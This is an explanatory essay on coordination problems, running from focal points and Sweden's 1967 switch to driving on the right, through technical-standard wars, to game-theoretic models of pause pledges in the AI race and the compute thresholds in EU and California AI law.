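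The stakes would be higher in government. If a law were worth $1 billion to an industry, and propping up the price cost it 4 cents a contract, opponents would have to sell it 25 billion contracts to make the manipulation unprofitable. A national market would attract many more traders than MetaDAO does, but no trial has shown whether it would attract enough to prevent this. MetaDAO's members can also sell their tokens if they dislike how it is run, which is much easier than leaving a country.

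Ford's sales market is a better model for a first public trial. A health ministry could run a market in which its staff forecast next week's hospital admissions, then compare the market price with the official forecast. The trial would cost little and give an answer within days. Success would support using markets for other short-term forecasts. It would be much weaker evidence for using them to judge a pension reform, because the effects take decades to appear and the government can't both adopt and reject the reform to compare the results.

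## How does a government or standards body move everyone at once?

A government can sometimes get a whole group to switch just by announcing which option to choose. This works when people mainly want to make the same choice as each other and only need to know what the others will choose.

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described asking people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York City if they hadn't arranged a place and couldn't communicate. More than half chose Grand Central Station, and almost all chose noon. Schelling called options like these focal points, and they don't have to be better than the alternatives. The people he asked lived in New Haven, where trains to New York run to Grand Central, and another group might have chosen somewhere else.

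In *A Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law* (2000), the legal scholar Richard McAdams recounts Schelling's other results. When people tried to match a partner's choice of heads or tails, 86% chose heads. When they could name any positive number, 40% chose 1.

A more formal experiment by Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, separated what comes to mind from what people expect of others. The researchers asked 88 people to name any flower, and 35.2% named a rose. They asked another 90 to name the flower an unknown partner would name, paying them more if they matched, and 66.7% named a rose. Two people from the first group would both have said "rose" about 12% of the time, compared with 44% for two from the second. Many in the second group probably thought of another flower first, then realised a rose was a safer guess. People who were trying to match did so significantly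 more often on 19 of 20 such questions.

Outsiders can create a focal point where none exists. In one experiment that McAdams describes, pairs chose among three equally good options and picked the same one 40% of the time. When the experimenters publicly recommended one option, 98% matched. The recommendation changed what each person expected the other to do, without changing what anyone would earn.

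### Law without the fine

Economists usually assume that a law works by attaching a fine or a prison term to an act, so that people do less of it. McAdams argues that a law can also work as a focal point. If a country had no driving convention, a government could create one by announcing that everyone should keep left, even if it never punished anyone for keeping right. A speed limit does need a penalty, because a driver in a hurry may gain by speeding whatever other drivers do.

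Focal points can also settle some conflicts. McAdams considers two strangers, a smoker and a non-smoker, who can each insist on getting their way or give in. The first number in each cell is the smoker's payoff.

| | Non-smoker gives in | Non-smoker insists |
|---|---|---|
| Smoker gives in | 1, 1 | 0, 2 |
| Smoker insists | 2, 0 | −2, −2 |

If both insist, they end up in an argument that neither wants. The smoker should insist only if he thinks the non-smoker is more than two-thirds likely to give in. A "no smoking" sign makes her seem less likely to give in. If he now puts the chance at one-half, insisting is worth 0 on average and giving in is worth 0.5, so he puts out his cigarette. The non-smoker has read the same sign and expects him to give in, so she is more willing to object. The sign can therefore work even if no official enforces it.

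Medieval Iceland is a more extreme case. For several hundred years its courts had no police or sheriffs, and the winner's relatives enforced the judgments. McAdams suggests that a ruling worked partly by making both families expect the winner to fight and the loser to back down.

McAdams doesn't think focal points remove the need for penalties. An exceptionally good fighter may gain by ignoring a ruling, and a driver may briefly cross to the wrong side of the road to get a parking space. Habit can also be stronger than an announcement. In a country where everyone already keeps right, he thinks an unenforced order to keep left would probably fail, because past behavior is itself a focal point.

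### Sweden changes sides

Sweden replaced such a habit in 1967, when its drivers switched from the left side of the road to the right. Drivers in Norway and Finland already kept right, so people had to change sides at the border, as MoneyWeek's *Sweden switches to driving on right-hand side of the road* recounts. According to Amusing Planet's *Dagen H* (2019), as many as 90% of Swedish cars had the steering wheel on the left, which made it harder to see past the car in front when overtaking. *Sweden changes right hand driving* reports that accidents involving Swedish cars abroad and foreign cars in Sweden were rising faster than the number of border crossings.

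No driver could fix this alone. In McAdams's example, each driver gets a payoff of -20 from meeting an oncoming car on the same side of the road and 0 from passing it safely. Changing sides then makes sense only if more than half of the other drivers have changed. Even a driver who preferred the right, and gained 1 from each safe pass there, would need about 49% of the others to have moved first. Small groups that switched early would have caused crashes long before they reached that share.

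About 83% of Swedish voters chose to keep driving on the left in a 1955 referendum, so it isn't obvious that Swedes saw it as an inadequate equilibrium. The government decided in 1963 to switch to the right anyway, and set the date for 3 September 1967. One reason not to wait, according to The Daily Omnivore's *Dagen H* (2011), was that every car would need new headlamps. Most cars still used cheap standard ones, but manufacturers were moving to expensive model-specific lamps.

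The government then spent heavily to make the date believable, paying most of the cost of the change. Bus companies bought more than 1,000 buses with doors on the right and put doors on both sides of another 8,000, according to the Adam Smith Institute's *When Sweden switched driving lanes*. This made it hard to doubt that the government would go through with the switch or that other drivers had heard about it. A pamphlet gave the date and introduced a new hexagonal sign with an H for *höger* (right), according to 99% Invisible, and drivers put H stickers inside their windscreens. The planners also studied when people should start practising, and concluded that training before the switch could do more harm than good.

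On the night of the switch, the authorities kept most private cars off the roads while crews changed signs, some 360,000 of them according to Rare Historical Photos. At 4:50 a.m. the remaining drivers stopped, moved to the right-hand side and waited ten minutes before driving on, according to Popular Science. The pause let drivers see that others had crossed before anyone had to rely on it. From 5 a.m., anyone who kept left would have met oncoming traffic, just as anyone who kept right would have the day before.

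Rare Historical Photos counts 157 minor accidents that day, 32 of them with injuries. The Daily Omnivore gives 125 accidents for the following Monday, compared with 130 to 198 on earlier Mondays. Insurance claims fell by 40% at first, but the Adam Smith Institute reports that accidents returned to their previous level within weeks, so the early fall probably came from nervous drivers taking more care. The switch was a clear success as coordination, but these figures don't show that keeping right made Swedish roads safer.

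### When people want to match on different things

Once Sweden had chosen a side, few drivers had any reason to hold out for the other. But focal points become much less reliable when people prefer different options. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, tested this with pairs of students who each chose X or Y and won money only if they matched. When both options paid $5 to each player, the pairs matched about 64% of the time. When one player got ten cents more for matching on X and the other got ten cents more for matching on Y, they matched only about 38% of the time, worse than if everyone had tossed a coin. Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2019), in *Focal points and payoff information in tacit bargaining*, also note that a payoff gap of about 2% pushed matching below chance.

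Even ten cents gave the students something to think about besides which letter stood out. Two students failed to coordinate if each insisted on their own favourite, or if each politely chose the other's.

Theory also predicts trouble when the gap is large. In an example McAdams takes from work on mediation, two people want to meet, but one place is worth 5 to the first and 1 to the second, and the other is worth the reverse. If they choose at random, with odds that neither can improve on alone, they meet only 28% of the time and get 0.83 each on average. Either would get 1 by always going to the other's preferred place, if the other always went there too. If a mediator tosses a coin to pick the place and both go there, they get 3 each on average. The mediator can't punish anyone, but neither person gains by disobeying alone.

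People do reject recommendations that seem unfair. In another experiment, pairs could divide 10 points as 7 and 3, 5 and 5, or 3 and 7, and the experimenters recommended one of the unequal splits. When the recommendations favoured the same side in all six rounds, more than half the players ignored them and stayed with 5 and 5. When the recommendations alternated, so that each side could expect the larger share three times, all the players eventually followed them.

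In *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance*, McAdams and Nadler (2005) had people play a game with the same structure as the smoking dispute. Players tended to reach whichever outcome a message highlighted, even when they knew a random device had picked the message. Legitimacy added to the effect, since a message from another participant had a significantly stronger effect only when that person had won the role on merit.

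It is much harder to say how often laws work this way outside the laboratory. In *Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law*, which reports two further tests, McAdams and Nadler accept that the theory is very hard to test in the field. Real laws usually come with penalties and some moral authority, so either of these, or coordination, could explain why people comply. Gulati notes that almost identical stop signs work much better in some countries than in others, and that most drivers in his hometown in India don't seem to understand them. A sign can coordinate only people who expect one another to respond to it. Nadler (2017) similarly argues that how people respond to a law depends on the groups they belong to.

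### One disc, then two

Companies choosing a technical standard face the same conflict. They all gain from a shared format, but each wants that format to be its own, because whoever owns the patents on it collects royalties.

In 1995, Sony and Philips were preparing one disc to replace videotape, and Toshiba and Time Warner were preparing another. Computer makers, including IBM and Apple, wanted one disc for both films and data, and said they would support neither until the two groups agreed. The rivals settled within months. The DVD used Toshiba's method of building the disc and Sony and Philips's method of encoding the data, so both sides kept patents in the winning format.

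Ten years later, Sony and Toshiba failed to agree on a high-definition successor. Sony's Blu-ray disc held more data, while factories could make Toshiba's HD DVD on slightly modified DVD equipment. Both went on sale in 2006. Film studios split between the two formats, and many customers put off buying either. In January 2008, Warner Bros. announced that it would release films only on Blu-ray. Several large retailers dropped HD DVD within weeks, and Toshiba gave up on the format in February.

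One difference was that the designs were harder to combine. The two discs stored data at different depths, so one side would have had to give up the core of its design. The other was that no group both sides needed was insisting on a single format. Computer companies had joined opposite camps, with Microsoft supporting HD DVD and Apple supporting Blu-ray. In 1995, the computer makers had not only suggested a focal point but also made holding out less profitable by threatening to withhold their business. A standards body that can only publish a recommendation has less influence because it can't make that kind of threat.

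### Leaving the worst equilibrium

Groups can also fail when everyone wants the same thing. In a weakest-link game, the person who does least determines the result for all. An airport works a little like this, because a plane can't leave until the slowest crew has finished.

The economist John Van Huyck and two colleagues published the best-known test in 1990. Groups of 14 to 16 students each chose a number from 1 to 7. A player earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest number in the group, minus 10 cents times their own number. Each player earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and 70 cents if everyone chose 1, but a player who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned only 10 cents.

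All seven groups ended at the lowest outcome. In the first round, 31% of players chose 7 and only 2% chose 1. By the tenth, 72% chose 1. The players had no conflict of interest, but anyone who chose 7 was relying on everyone else to choose it too. Even if each of 14 other people is 95% likely to choose 7, the chance that they all will is slightly below 50%. When the same two people played together repeatedly, most pairs reached 7 and stayed there.

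In a 2006 experiment, Jordi Brandts and David Cooper studied how to raise a group's effort after it had fallen. In each group, four "employees" each chose to work 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 hours. They lost 5 points for each hour they worked, and everyone received a bonus for each hour worked by whoever worked least. An employee earned 200 points if nobody worked, and nothing if she worked 40 hours while someone else worked none. The bonus started at 6 points an hour, and most groups fell to little or no effort. The experimenters then raised the bonus.

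| Bonus per hour | Pay if all four work 40 hours | How likely the others must be to work 40 hours (if someone works none otherwise) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 240 | 83% |
| 8 | 320 | 63% |
| 10 | 400 | 50% |
| 14 | 560 | 36% |

Raising the bonus increased effort, but large increases did no more than small ones. According to the arithmetic in the last column, a bonus of 14 should have worked much better than one of 8. The increase may have worked partly as a signal to try again, since everyone learned of it at the same moment. Once groups had reached high effort, cutting the bonus had little effect. A government might therefore need to subsidise a new standard only until people have switched to it.

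In another experiment, published in 2007, Brandts and Cooper let managers send messages to their employees as well as change the bonus. Messages were more effective than money at getting groups out of the trap. Managers did best when they asked for a specific high level of effort and pointed out that everybody would gain from it.

### What makes an announcement easy to follow?

For an official announcement to move everyone at once, people have to know that the others have heard it. McAdams thinks law has an advantage here, because newspapers report new laws and the risk of a penalty gives people a reason to find out about them. Law can also stand out from competing advice. If dozens of organisations already recommend three different systems of measurement, one more recommendation changes little, but an official choice may still settle the matter if people see it as the only public recommendation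 among many private ones.

The instruction also has to mean the same thing to everyone. Suppose the rule at a crossroads is that drivers on the larger road go first. When the roads are nearly the same size, both drivers may think they have priority and collide, even though both are following the rule. A sign on one of the roads removes the doubt. Stating a limit as a number can also remove doubt, which is part of the appeal of compute thresholds for AI. But a precise limit gives little reassurance if nobody can check whether a rival has complied.

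A focal point doesn't have to divide the gains equally. Schelling observed that drivers would respect a road's dividing line even if it were well off-centre, because keeping to a narrow lane is better than a head-on crash. But if one lane is too narrow for a car, drivers will ignore the line.

Even a fair and precise announcement fails if people gain by ignoring it while others comply. In the version of the journal game where those who stay behind gain most, a funder would need to set a penalty as well as a date.

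## Is the AI race a problem that conditional pledges can solve?

People who want AI developers to keep racing often argue that if one developer stops, a worse one will get there first. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online post that disputes this argument, notes that the argument treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma. If the race is one, a promise to pause on condition that others do needs a penalty behind it, as in the journal game where those who stay behind gain most. If the race is a coordination game, trust is enough. Which game it is depends on the payoffs, especially on how bad a catastrophe would be.

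### Two developers

Suppose two developers each choose to pause or race. If there is no catastrophe, each gets 50 when they make the same choice; when only one races, it gets 90 for its lead and the other gets 10. A catastrophe replaces these gains with a loss of *L* for each developer. The chance of a catastrophe is 5% if both pause, 20% if one races and 30% if both race. These figures are illustrative.

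| One developer's choice | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.95 × 50 − 0.05*L* | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2*L* |
| Race | 0.8 × 90 − 0.2*L* | 0.7 × 50 − 0.3*L* |

If the rival pauses, pausing is worth 47.5 − 0.05*L* and racing is worth 72 − 0.2*L*, so pausing is better when *L* is above about 163. If the rival races, pausing is worth 8 − 0.2*L* and racing is worth 35 − 0.3*L*, so pausing is better only when *L* is above 270. The next table gives one developer's payoff for a value of *L* in each range.

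| *L* | Both pause | It races, rival pauses | It pauses, rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 42.5 | 52 | −12 | 5 |
| 200 | 37.5 | 32 | −32 | −25 |
| 300 | 32.5 | 12 | −52 | −55 |

When *L* is 100, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Both developers would rather pause together than race together, but each gains 9.5 by racing while the other pauses. The penalty for breaking a pledge must therefore be more than 9.5.

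When *L* is 200, the race is a coordination game. If its rival pauses, a developer gets 37.5 by pausing too and 32 by racing, so a trusted conditional pledge is enough to get both to pause. Pausing is the better choice only if the developer is at least 56% sure that its rival will pause. That threshold is 91% when *L* is 170 and 13% when *L* is 250. When *L* is 300, each developer does better by pausing even if the other races.

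*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said in January 2026 that they would favour a pause if their competitors paused too. Their statements fit a coordination game, but a developer in a prisoner's dilemma could sincerely say the same, since it also prefers a joint pause to a joint race.

*L* includes only what a developer loses on top of its gains from AI, so it is 0 for a company that cares only about those gains. The race is a coordination game for a company only if it considers a catastrophe more than three times as bad as a shared success is good. Executives who expect a catastrophe to kill them and their families might well consider it that bad.

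### Which assumptions matter most?

| Change to the assumptions | If the rival pauses, pause when *L* is above | If the rival races, pause when *L* is above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 163 | 270 |
| A sole lead is worth 70, not 90 | 57 | 270 |
| Falling behind is worth 20, not 10 | 163 | 190 |
| One racer is as dangerous as two (30%) | 62 | No value is high enough |
| The risk if both pause is 15%, not 5% | 590 | 270 |

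If one racer is as dangerous as two, a developer that pauses alone gives up its gains without making anyone safer. It should therefore race if its rival does, however large *L* is. But a joint pause is still stable whenever *L* is above 62, so a conditional pledge could work even if people are right that a rival would cause the catastrophe anyway.

A pause can also fail to make AI much safer, for example if the developers don't use the time for safety research. With a 15% risk under a joint pause and an *L* between 270 and 590, each developer wants to race if the other pauses and to pause if the other races, as in the dispute between the smoker and the non-smoker. Neither developer would therefore keep a promise to pause together.

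*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) identifies five conditions that favour cooperation. Developers are more likely to cooperate if they trust one another, gain a lot from all developing AI responsibly, and lose a lot if they all act irresponsibly. It also helps if they lose little by cooperating when others don't, and gain little by defecting. In the two-developer model, meeting the last two conditions means raising the 10 and lowering the 90. The paper suggests correcting mistaken beliefs, such as the belief that developers can safely ignore safety risks, and making it common knowledge that others understand the stakes. This is easier than imposing penalties, but it helps only if developers are mistaken.

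### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known early model, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI is safe with probability *s*. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* measures the enmity between teams.

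Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If one of *n* teams cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning is worth *se* more to it than losing. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, so the extra risk lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/*n*. The gain and the loss balance at a safety level of *s* = *μ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. The race therefore becomes more dangerous with more teams (higher *n*), greater enmity (higher *e*) or a smaller role for capability (lower *μ*).

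The table gives the chance of disaster when *μ* is 2 and enmity is at its maximum of 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowing other teams' capabilities raises the risk, because a team that learns its rival is close behind has a reason to skimp on safety. Halving the enmity between two teams lowers the risk from 33% to 19% when each knows only its own capability, and from 42% to 23% when each knows both teams'. Adding teams usually raises the risk, but can lower it when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot, because then only weak teams skimp on safety, and they are less likely to win.

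The model barely allows for a very large *L*, because a disaster is never worse than a bitter enemy's success. The teams also choose their safety levels only once and can't respond to one another. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that agreements could move teams to a safer outcome, but that secrecy might make them harder to reach.

### Races between states

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence would be a coordination game. The usual reason for racing is that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. They argue that if this is true, a rival might attack to stop the project, losing control of the system would be ruinous, and the few people in charge of it could overthrow their own government.

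In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that the other will. They conclude that states need less trust when a joint pause is much better than a joint race, but this doesn't always hold. In the two-developer model with an *L* of 170, a joint pause is 55 better than a joint race, but each developer has to be 91% sure that the other will pause. This is because a developer that pauses instead of racing gains only 1 if its rival also pauses, but loses 10 if its rival races.

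The risk of a large catastrophe also does not deter a state that thinks losing the race would be just as bad. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If the United States considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, it will build. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) challenge the case for racing even for a state that cares only about its own interests, partly by questioning how decisive the winner's advantage would be.

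In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) calculate how bad losing control of AI has to be before a state would pause. They measure this harm as a multiple of the benefit of a safe win, and assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if the racer wins. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race, with fairly little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas imply that if the harm is between about 1.6 and 8.9 times the benefit, each state will pause if it trusts the other to do so.

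The result changes if one state is ahead. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both raced or both paused. Once the cost is above about 1.4, the leader should pause even if the laggard races. The laggard should race against a pausing leader until the cost reaches about 3.6, because cutting corners is its best chance of catching up. Between those two costs, the leader pauses, the laggard races, and a conditional pledge fails because the laggard wouldn't keep it.

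A state that "pauses" in this model can still win, so pausing here is closer to careful development than to a ban. Two of the researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree it can be safe. Roussel and colleagues cite open letters, polls and government summits as evidence that people increasingly fear losing control of AI. These show growing concern, but they don't show that any government fears a catastrophe more than it wants to win.

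*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion, that players will race however large the catastrophe might be if coming first brings a large enough advantage. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that adding existential and systemic risks that build up over time to the model could create conditions for cooperation. These models disagree mainly because they assume different payoffs, and nobody has measured the real ones.

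### What if developers can watch each other?

AI developers can keep adjusting how fast they advance. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this with two firms that continually choose their speed while safety research progresses at a fixed, slower speed. The firms care only about profits. Whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety research, there is a risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits.

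Their model also has three ranges of disaster rate. With one set of illustrative numbers, only racing is stable when the rate is below 0.5 per unit of time. Between 0.5 and 1, both racing and keeping pace with safety are stable, and above 1, racing at full speed is no longer stable. Below 0.5, both firms earn more by racing together than by slowing down together, so they have no use for a pledge, although the rest of society might benefit from one.

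In the middle range, the firms can sustain restraint if each keeps pace with safety as long as the other does, and races forever once either stops. This is a conditional pledge, with permanent racing as the penalty for breaking it. It works because a firm that starts racing gets only a short lead before its rival responds.

Hidden progress weakens that penalty, because a firm that can develop a model internally for months before its rival finds out can build a lasting lead. Fudenberg and Koh show that in part of the middle range, restraint is stable only if the rival finds out soon enough. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, information made the race more dangerous because teams learned how close their rivals were but couldn't respond to what those rivals did. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond, so seeing what a rival does lets a firm carry out its threat.

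### When they disagree about the danger

Suppose developer A thinks *L* is 200 and developer B thinks it is 100. B will race whatever A does. If A knows this, it will race too, because racing gives it −25 and pausing gives it −32. A would have kept a mutual pledge, but B wouldn't. A penalty on B of more than 9.5 would solve the problem, or A could offer B a payment of 10 to pause. A would still be much better off after the payment, as long as it could check that B had paused.

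If A thinks *L* is 300, its position is worse because it will pause even if B races, and B gets 52 by racing while A pauses. A could threaten to race unless B pauses, but B has little reason to believe the threat, since carrying it out would leave A worse off. For the threat to work, A would have to bind itself in advance so that it couldn't back down.

Two developers who agree on *L* can also end up racing if each doubts that the other agrees. Suppose both think *L* is 200, but each thinks there is a 50% chance that the other puts it at 100. Each is then at most 50% sure that its rival will pause, which is less than the 56% it needs to pause itself, so both race.

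Fudenberg and Koh study a similar problem in which each firm fears that its rival will never stop. In one example, if a firm thinks its rival is less than about 9% likely to be willing to stop, both race until disaster strikes. Between 9% and 17%, they might instead both stop immediately. Above 17%, racing until disaster is no longer certain, and it becomes less likely as trust grows. These figures are low because racing in the example is extremely dangerous. Faster news of a rival's decision makes stopping first less risky, but it also reduces what a firm loses by waiting for the other to stop.

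### More than two

If a single racer is enough to spoil the pause, each developer has to trust all the others, which is harder when there are more of them. Suppose *L* is 200 and each rival is independently 90% likely to keep its pledge. With five rivals, the chance that all of them keep their pledges is 59%, just above the 56% that a developer needs. With six, the chance falls to 53%, so every developer should race.

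Fudenberg and Koh are more optimistic about firms that can immediately see each other stop. Once technology reaches the point where a lone remaining firm would choose to stop, each firm knows that if it stops, the rest will follow. This holds for any number of firms, but it assumes that every firm can see what the others do and knows that they are all rational. A pledge could also cover only the leading developers, as long as the others are too far behind to catch up during the pause.

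### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Uncertainty about where a catastrophe begins can do more damage than uncertainty about how bad it would be. Suppose ten countries must together cut 100 units of pollution, at a cost of 1 per unit, to avoid a disaster that would cost each of them 30. If the other nine cut 90 units between them, the tenth does better to pay 10 to cut the rest than to lose 30, which makes this a coordination game.

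Now suppose the countries know only that the required cut is somewhere between 50 and 150 units, with every amount equally likely. Each extra unit within that range lowers the risk of disaster by one percentage point. That is worth 0.3 to the country that makes the cut and 3 to all ten countries together, so each country would rather leave the cuts to the others, and they are back in a prisoner's dilemma. If the range were less than 30 units wide, each extra unit would be worth more than 1 to the country making the cut, and they would again face a coordination game.

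Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested this idea in a laboratory experiment on climate negotiations, published in 2012. Groups of ten students chose how much to contribute towards avoiding a shared loss. They could first propose a target and pledge contributions, but the pledges weren't binding. Groups that knew how much they needed to contribute mostly avoided the loss, while groups that knew only that the amount lay within a wide range mostly didn't. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference. In a second experiment, published in 2014, they varied the width of the range, and groups did much better when it was narrow.

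AI developers are more like the groups that were unsure of the threshold, since nobody knows which level of capability would make a catastrophe likely. Their position may be worse, because the students at least agreed on the range, while some developers doubt that any level is dangerous. This is a reason to expect non-binding pledges to fail.

But the students contributed only once, whereas developers can watch each other and change course. In *Racing to Ruin*, the firms don't know where the danger begins either, and they can still stop if the next step is risky enough compared with the gain from it. The size of the loss matters here too. If each country lost 300 in a disaster instead of 30, each unit cut would be worth 3 to the country making it, even with the wide range.

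Developers could also agree on a limit of their own, such as a maximum amount of computation for training a model. That would make it clearer who had broken a pledge. But going slightly over the limit would add only a little to the risk of catastrophe, so a penalty might still be needed to deter developers from doing it.

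## Do compute thresholds and capability levels give AI rules a point to agree on?

Developers who wanted to pause together would first have to agree on where to stop. They could choose an amount of training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, or a capability level, which is a defined degree of dangerous ability, such as breaking into well-defended computer systems without human help. Compute is much easier to measure, but the danger comes from what a model can do.

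### Counting the operations

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. For each token, training performs about six operations per parameter: two to make the prediction and four to work out how to improve it. Training compute is therefore about 6 × parameters × training tokens.

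Meta trained the largest of its Llama 3.1 models, released in 2024, with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta used about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train the model, nearly four times the main threshold in European law and 38% of the threshold in California law. To reach 10^26, it would have needed to train the same model on about 41 trillion tokens. A developer chooses the model's size and the number of training tokens before training starts, so it knows in advance which side of a threshold the model will be on.

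Large training runs are also hard to hide. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and might manage 40% of that in training. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 32,000 chips three months. Suppliers would notice an order of that size, though they might not know whether the buyer was training one large model or serving customers.

### What crossing the line triggers

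The EU's main threshold is 10^25 FLOP. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model trained with more than this is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and therefore to pose a systemic risk. A lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, helps decide whether a model counts as general-purpose. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), this figure is only a guide, and models on either side of it may be exceptions.

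California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* explains that this total includes compute used for fine-tuning and later modifications. Most of the law's duties fall only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. New York's RAISE Act uses the same two figures but doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 also includes a revenue test.

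| Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|
| EU, about 10^23 FLOP | Technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data |
| EU, 10^25 FLOP | Assess and reduce systemic risks, test the model against attack, report serious incidents and keep it secure |
| California, 10^26 FLOP | Publish a report with each new model and report critical safety incidents |
| California, 10^26 FLOP and revenue above $500 million | Also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks |
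| New York from 2027, 10^26 FLOP and revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and report safety incidents |

A company can cross any of these thresholds, for example by training a model with 10^27 FLOP, if it does the testing and paperwork. The laws therefore give companies a common point at which to start disclosing risks, which is much less than a shared limit on development.

The revenue test makes the point of agreement less precise. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors and no sales could use well over 10^26 operations to train a model and still avoid most of California's duties. An earlier version of the bill set the revenue threshold at $100 million, but its sponsors raised it to meet opponents' concerns, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Revenue is a reasonable guide to whether a company can afford to comply, but a poor guide to how dangerous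 its model is. In its findings, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature accepts that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and may need another law.

### Where the two numbers came from

The threshold of 10^26 operations entered American policy in October 2023, when President Biden ordered developers to tell the government about training runs above it. No known model had used that much compute in training, so the order was aimed at the next generation. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

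By then California had tried to use the same threshold in SB 1047, a stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of over $100 million, according to another California State Assembly analysis. Newsom objected that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which kept the 10^26 FLOP threshold but dropped the cost requirement.

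Two states put the 10^26 threshold into law after the order that introduced it had ended and a bill that used it had failed. Nobody has shown that models become dangerous at 10^26 rather than at 4 × 10^25. Lawmakers seem to have kept 10^26 partly because it was round and already familiar, as focal points often are.

European lawmakers set their threshold at 10^25 FLOP in December 2023. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), they wanted to capture the most advanced models, which only a handful of companies were then developing. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated that OpenAI had used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, the leading model of the time. The European threshold was therefore just below the frontier, and the American one was some way above it. The compute used to train Llama 3.1 fell between the two thresholds.

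### A fixed number with a changing meaning

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, a 2024 study by Epoch AI researchers, estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold reduction each year. If AI systems speed up this research, the compute needed could fall faster. The table shows how much compute would reproduce an ability that first took 10^26 FLOP.

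| Years later | Efficiency improves threefold a year | Efficiency improves sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

The training compute needed for the ability falls to 10^25 operations after about 25 months at the slower rate, or about 15 months at the faster rate. By then, a law that required safeguards at 10^26 operations would miss models that have the ability but were trained with a tenth as much compute.

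In December 2024 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released an early example, DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is below Europe's threshold, which Llama 3.1 exceeds, and less than a tenth of Llama's total. DeepSeek reported that its model was nonetheless better than Llama on most tests.

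Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. It should fall as efficiency improves if the aim is to catch a particular dangerous ability. A threshold meant to catch the most advanced models may have to rise, because companies use more compute each year and many ordinary models eventually cross a fixed line. The EU's definition of high-impact capabilities, quoted on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website, compares a model with the most advanced ones. That fits the aim of catching the most advanced models, although people often defend the threshold as if it were meant to catch a particular dangerous ability.

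Rules also differ in who can change the threshold. The European Commission can amend its threshold by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, to keep up with better algorithms and hardware. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that California's Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions, which the Legislature has to adopt. Earlier drafts would have let the Attorney General make the change. Frequent revision keeps a threshold accurate, but each revision lets companies lobby for a number that suits them and leaves others unsure what next year's rule will be. Announcing a schedule in advance, such as a cut by two-thirds each January, would reduce these problems, but the rate could turn out to be wrong.

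Some gains in ability barely raise a model's total training compute. Since 2024, developers have trained models to reason at length before answering. A model that writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning instead of 1,000 uses roughly a hundred times as much compute on the question, but its training compute is the same. A developer can also train a small model on a larger one's answers. The EU's rules count compute used to generate training data, but an outsider may find it hard to tell how much of the large model's compute should count toward the small one.

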